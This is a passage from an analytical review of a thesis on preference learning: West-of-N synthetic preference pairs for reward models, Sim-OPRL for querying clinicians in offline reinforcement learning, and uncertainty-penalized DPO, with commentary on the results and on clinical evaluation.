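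West-of-N also improved models that started from synthetic pairs. On Reddit, accuracy rose by 1.9% in relative terms when the starting data came from RLAIF and by 1.3% when it came from RLCD. On UltraFeedback, where Gemma 2B started from AI-labelled pairs, it rose by 2.0%. A developer could therefore use the method without human comparisons, as long as the first labels are good enough. The gains were generally smaller when the base model was less accurate.

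In a second round, the team trained the language model against the new reward model, then sampled fresh responses from the language model and built new pairs. The relative gain in accuracy over the original model shrank from 2.3% after the first round to 0.8% after the second, but the gain in GPT-4 win rate for the best of 64 responses grew from 3.0% to 11.0%.

Pace and colleagues attribute this to the change in the data. The held-out human pairs mostly contain responses that the language model would not write, so a reward model can get worse at scoring those while getting better at scoring the ones it will be used on. This explanation is plausible, and it is a good reason not to choose a reward model on accuracy alone. By the trained judge's ratings, however, the improvement was much smaller, with the gain rising only from 5.0% to 5.9%, so the size of the second-round benefit is uncertain.

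### Best-worst pairs and larger samples

Pace and colleagues cite three concurrent papers that also paired best and worst responses, but for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes this pairing as the conventional way to build DPO data, typically with five responses per prompt.

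Xiao and colleagues then raised the number of responses from 5 to 200 for versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The usual method of pairing the best response with the worst brought no steady improvement, and results got worse for the instruction-tuned Llama model. The problem was the rejected response. With 200 samples, replacing the worst response with one about two standard deviations below the average raised the instruction-tuned Llama model's win rate on a standard benchmark from 43.1% to 48.1%. The same change raised the instruction-tuned Mistral model's win rate by less than a point.

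One plausible reason is that the very worst response is too easy to reject. Best-worst pairs had the lowest training loss of the six kinds the team tracked but didn't produce the best model, which suggests overfitting. Xiao and colleagues recommend pairing the best of all the responses with the worst of a random five. With that rule, results mostly kept improving as the number of samples rose to 200.

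It is unclear how far this applies to West-of-N. DPO directly teaches the language model to avoid the rejected response, and the model may learn little from avoiding something it almost never writes. A reward model only has to rank the two responses. If response scores follow a bell curve, the worst of 64 is about 2.3 standard deviations below the average and the worst of 200 about 2.7, so Pace and colleagues may have sampled too few responses for any harm to appear. Testing reward models with several hundred responses per prompt, and with a less extreme rejected response, would settle the question.

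*Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) contains a hint of the same problem. Their method, LENS, makes new pairs without writing any text, by adding small random changes to the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent good and bad responses. Pushing the good and bad groups too far apart made the reward model worse, and the researchers suspect the resulting pairs were too easy.

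Tao and colleagues also tested text pairs made by ranking sampled responses and pairing the best with the worst, which is essentially the West-of-N step. When they used these pairs to expand a set of 1,000 human pairs eightfold, the score of the selected responses on Anthropic's data, as measured by a separate reward model, rose from 1.49 to 1.93. LENS reached 2.20 and generated its data 18 times faster. Best-worst pairs therefore helped a lot when human data were scarce, but the model that ranked them had trained on more than 100,000 human examples, which a developer short of data would not have.

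West-of-N did less well in a direct comparison by Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024). Their method, *RMBoost*, has a language model write one response and then improve or worsen it on named qualities such as relevance. They tested it against West-of-N, RLAIF and RLCD with four reward models on three datasets. West-of-N beat RLAIF in almost every case but always lost to RLCD, the reverse of what Pace's team mostly found. Adding West-of-N pairs to the human data on Reddit changed each reward model's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On a question-answering dataset, it lowered accuracy for three of the four, in one case from 70.3% to 67.2%.

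These results are evidence against West-of-N as a general way to raise accuracy, particularly when plenty of human data is available. They are weaker evidence about its use in reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues generated the pairs with the large model PaLM 2-L rather than the smaller language models whose responses the reward models would later rank, so the pairs were not on-policy. The main test was also accuracy on existing human comparisons, which had improved least in Pace's second round.

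## Learning from scarce or doubtful preferences, and Pace's stated views

A language model can write 64 summaries in a few seconds for West-of-N to compare, but a hospital has only one record of each patient's stay, and a doctor has to compare the stays. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the comparisons that teach a learner the most when it cannot try out any treatment. Pace gave a talk on this at the University of Mannheim's *Workshop on Reinforcement Learning 2025*.

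### Recorded and simulated patients

The learner starts with records of what happened to patients, but no reward. It can show an expert two courses of events and ask which is better. From the records it learns an environment model, which predicts the next state after each action, and from the answers it learns a reward model. Both are ensembles, meaning several neural networks trained on different samples of the data, and the spread of their predictions measures uncertainty. The final policy maximises

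$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,\hat R - \lambda_1 u^R - \lambda_2 u^T\,]$$

where *R̂* is the estimated reward, *u*ᴿ and *u*ᵀ are the uncertainties about the reward and the environment, and the two λs set how heavily each one counts.

In 2022 Shin, Dragan and Brown proposed choosing the pairs to show from the records, a method called Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL). One version picks pairs at random, and the other picks the pair on which the reward models disagree most.

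Sim-OPRL, the alternative from Pace and colleagues, shows the expert simulated patients. For each reward model in the ensemble, it finds the policy that would be best if that model were right. It then runs these policies in the environment model and picks two of the resulting patient histories on which the reward models disagree strongly. The expert therefore spends time distinguishing between policies that might be the best one, whereas with OPRL they may spend it on treatments that no good policy would use.

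When choosing questions, Sim-OPRL is pessimistic about the environment but seeks out uncertainty about the reward. It asks about pairs on which its reward models disagree, because an expert's answer can settle whether a state is good or bad. The answer gives no information about whether a treatment would lead to that state, and the final policy will avoid poorly understood states anyway, so asking about them would waste a question.

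In the smallest test problem, every recorded course of events passes through the same bad state. OPRL has no course that avoids this state to use for comparison, so it learns slowly that the state is bad. Sim-OPRL can simulate such a course and get a direct comparison.

### How many answers each method needs

The paper proves an upper bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. The bound is the sum of an environment part, which shrinks as records accumulate, and a reward part, which shrinks as answers accumulate. Halving either part takes roughly four times as much data. For OPRL, the reward part has an extra multiplier, which can be very large when the recorded courses are a poor guide to the best policy. Sim-OPRL's bound doesn't have this multiplier, but both methods need records that cover the best policy reasonably well.

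Suppose the goal is to come within ε of the best policy, and errors in the environment model already cost ε*ᵀ*. The number of answers needed then grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(\epsilon - \epsilon_T)^2}$$

If the target is 20 points and the environment model accounts for 10 of them, the denominator is 100. If it accounts for 15, the denominator is 25, and the learner needs four times as many answers. A better environment model can therefore save a lot of expert time.

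The theorems assume that experts answer according to the Bradley-Terry formula and that the uncertainty estimates are reliable. They also give only upper limits on the error, so they don't prove that Sim-OPRL always needs fewer answers.

The experiments are more direct evidence. The table, from Pace's thesis, gives the average number of answers each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. Only the method in the last column can experiment in the true environment.

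| Task | OPRL, random pairs | OPRL, uncertain pairs | Sim-OPRL | With experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small problem described above | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid with obstacles | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Simulated running robot | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis | never | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Sim-OPRL needs the fewest answers on every task. On the grid, maze and robot tasks it needs only about a quarter to a third fewer than the better version of OPRL, but the saving on sepsis is much larger. At two minutes per comparison, 225 answers would take a doctor seven and a half hours, while 642 would take more than 21.

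All five tasks are simulations, and no clinicians answered the questions. Real experts would be less consistent, since the clinicians in the study of hidden confounding often disagreed with one another. The sepsis simulator comes from that study, but here the learner is given each patient's diabetes status, so hidden confounding cannot bias the environment models.

Further tests on the small problem supported the design. Results got worse when the team removed the pessimism from the simulated courses or from the final policy, or stopped Sim-OPRL from seeking out uncertainty about the reward. Both methods did best when the recorded decisions were good but varied. When every recorded decision was optimal, all the courses looked alike, so neither the environment model nor the reward model could learn much.

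Pace and colleagues see another advantage in medicine, where hospitals restrict access to patient records, because experts can judge synthetic patients instead of real ones. But a simulated patient's condition may develop in ways no real patient's would, and a doctor's opinion of such a case is of little use. OPRL avoids this problem because it shows only real events.

In the thesis, Pace suggests that a strategy like Sim-OPRL might also reduce the number of human labels needed for language models. It should be easier to apply there because a "course of events" is usually a single response, which the language model can write without relying on an environment model that could be wrong.

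### An example of what pessimism costs

Better questions cannot correct the errors in a poor environment model. Pace gives a small example with two actions and an outcome worth either 1 or 0. Action A leads to the good outcome 80% of the time and action B 40% of the time, so the best policy chooses A and has an average value of 0.8.

The learner knows which outcome is good and estimates that A and B each have a 50% chance of producing it, give or take 40 percentage points for A and 10 for B. Each range contains the true value. Because the learner is pessimistic, it values each option at the low end of its range, which is 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B. It therefore chooses B and earns 0.4, half of what A would have earned. More preference data would not help, because the learner already knows the true reward.

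Pace uses the example to show that a learner that has to estimate the reward can sometimes beat one that knows it. Suppose the learner cannot tell which outcome is better and values each at 0.5, give or take 0.5. In the worst case both actions are then worth nothing, so the learner is indifferent between them and may happen to pick A and earn 0.8. The loss caused by pessimism about the environment is therefore not a strict minimum, although beating it here takes luck.

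The first half of the example matters more for medicine. A pessimistic learner can reject the better treatment just because the records contain too little evidence about it, and only more evidence about that treatment would change its choice.

### Uncertain pairs in direct preference optimization

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) applied pessimism to training language models on preference data that may contain mistakes. They worked with direct preference optimization (DPO), which does not train a separate reward model. For each preference pair, DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference copy of the model.

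In symbols, each response has an implicit reward

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

which is positive if training has made the response more likely. The size of an update depends on the gap between the two implicit rewards. If the preferred response is one point ahead, the update has a weight of 0.27; if it is one point behind, the weight is 0.73. This helps when the labels are right. But a good model will tend to disagree with a wrong label, so DPO pushes it hardest on just those pairs.

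The simplest remedy is to subtract the uncertainty from the reward. In DPO, however, only the difference between the two responses matters, so if both are equally uncertain the penalty cancels out. Houliston and colleagues' main method instead multiplies the reward:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\, e^{-u(x,y)/\tau}\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here *u* is the spread of the scores that an ensemble of reward models gives the response, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. At the medium setting, the penalty divides the reward of a response with average uncertainty by 1.3.

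It is less clear that this has the intended effect of weakening the training signal from doubtful pairs. In the training formula the researchers derive, the factor becomes *e*^(*u*/τ) and multiplies each implicit reward. If the factor is 1.3 for both responses, the update at the start of training is 30% stronger than in ordinary DPO. It becomes weaker only once the preferred response is a little over one point ahead, which may never happen for a mislabelled pair. Elsewhere in the paper, the factor appears with a minus sign, which would weaken the early updates, so there is some doubt about which version the experiments tested.

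The team trained GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Five small reward models supplied the uncertainty estimates and scored the final responses. The table gives average scores, with both penalties at the medium setting.

| Training | 500 test prompts | 50 most uncertain prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | −0.026 | −0.253 |
| Ordinary DPO | −0.001 | −0.271 |
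| DPO, uncertainty subtracted | 0.021 | −0.292 |
| DPO, reward multiplied | 0.099 | −0.083 |

The multiplied penalty beat ordinary DPO at all three strengths the team tried, and on the 500 prompts the difference is much larger than the standard error of about 0.011. The difference is still small, since under the Bradley-Terry formula people would prefer a response with a 0.1-point lead about 52.5% of the time.

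This is very weak evidence about large models. The language model in the main West-of-N experiments was about 30 times larger than GPT-2 Medium. Ordinary DPO hardly improved GPT-2 Medium, so it was an easy baseline to beat. The reward models picked the right response in only 67% of held-out pairs, and using them both to set the penalty and to grade the result may have favoured the penalised models. Houliston and colleagues call their experiments illustrative and ask for tests on more powerful models.

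### Pace's views on method and data

In the last chapter of the thesis, Pace draws two general lessons: exploit structure and control uncertainty. Exploiting structure means building knowledge about a problem into the model, such as the fact that warning signs grow stronger as an emergency approaches. Controlling uncertainty means identifying where a model is unsure and limiting the harm that causes. Pace counts West-of-N as an example of this because it keeps only the pairs whose labels look most certain.

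Pace expects both principles to hold for many other problems in machine learning, but acknowledges that the methods depend on assumptions, including the Bradley-Terry formula and the idea that a handful of compatible worlds is enough. The advice to control uncertainty is less useful when the uncertainty is poorly estimated. Ensembles are the usual way to estimate it, but Pace notes that they can require too much computation for large models.

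Pace also wants to bring causal inference into reward models, because hidden confounding can distort preferences as well as treatment policies. Suppose doctors compare recorded patient stays, and the patients who received few drugs were mostly less ill. A reward model might learn that fewer drugs are better, when the doctors actually preferred those stays because the illness was milder. Pace considers it unclear how best to separate causes from coincidences in data as complex as health records.

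Pace suggests asking experts which of two courses of events is more *likely*, as well as which is better. This seems one of the most useful ideas in the chapter, because it addresses the weakness in the two-action example. A doctor who knows that action A usually works could correct the environment model without anyone experimenting on a patient. Pace would also like to combine preferences with demonstrations of what experts do, though the two may conflict, and the learner would then need a way to choose between them.

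In the impact statement of *West-of-N*, Pace and colleagues note that the method depends on the quality of its original preference data. They suggest that developers could use the money saved on labelling to check both those data and the finished reward model. This is sensible, because the method could otherwise spread the first model's mistakes, but the statement doesn't specify how much checking would be enough.

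### Language models and clinicians

Pace argued that medicine still needs models built from patient data, even though language models can answer medical questions and summarise records. Pace described language models as "largely unable to support or replace clinicians" because they had trouble with real-time clinical reasoning and with decisions about individual patients, and could make up facts.

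Pace made that judgement in a thesis dated February 2025, citing studies from 2023. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the judgement is not a reliable guide to what they can do in late 2026.

Pace's proposal to combine the two kinds of model has held up better, because it does not depend on language models being weak. Large sets of hospital records can show how patients' conditions changed under different treatments, including patterns absent from the medical literature and therefore from a language model's training data. A specialised model could learn those patterns and pass its predictions to the language model. A more capable language model might do some of that analysis itself, but it would still need the records, and hidden confounding would still be a problem.

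Pace also wants to keep clinicians involved by training language models on their feedback, so that answers are correct and follow reasoning a doctor can understand. Pace expects this involvement, together with readable policies, to increase trust in decision support.

### Evaluation as the main obstacle

Pace names evaluation as the major remaining challenge for decision support. Researchers in robotics and fusion can test a policy in a physics-based simulator, and developers of language models can use other language models as judges, but medicine has nothing comparable. Pace says that the simulations and substitute measures used in the thesis simplify real decisions, often in biased ways, and that the surveys of doctors were small.

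Pace prefers to build much more realistic patient simulators from large datasets and expert knowledge, then ask clinicians to judge the treatment policies that do well, and finally run a clinical trial. This order makes sense because each step costs more than the one before. But a simulator learned from hospital records would inherit their hidden confounding, so a policy could do well in it for the same wrong reasons it looked good in the records. Simulators can screen out bad policies cheaply, but a good score is weak evidence that a policy would help patients.
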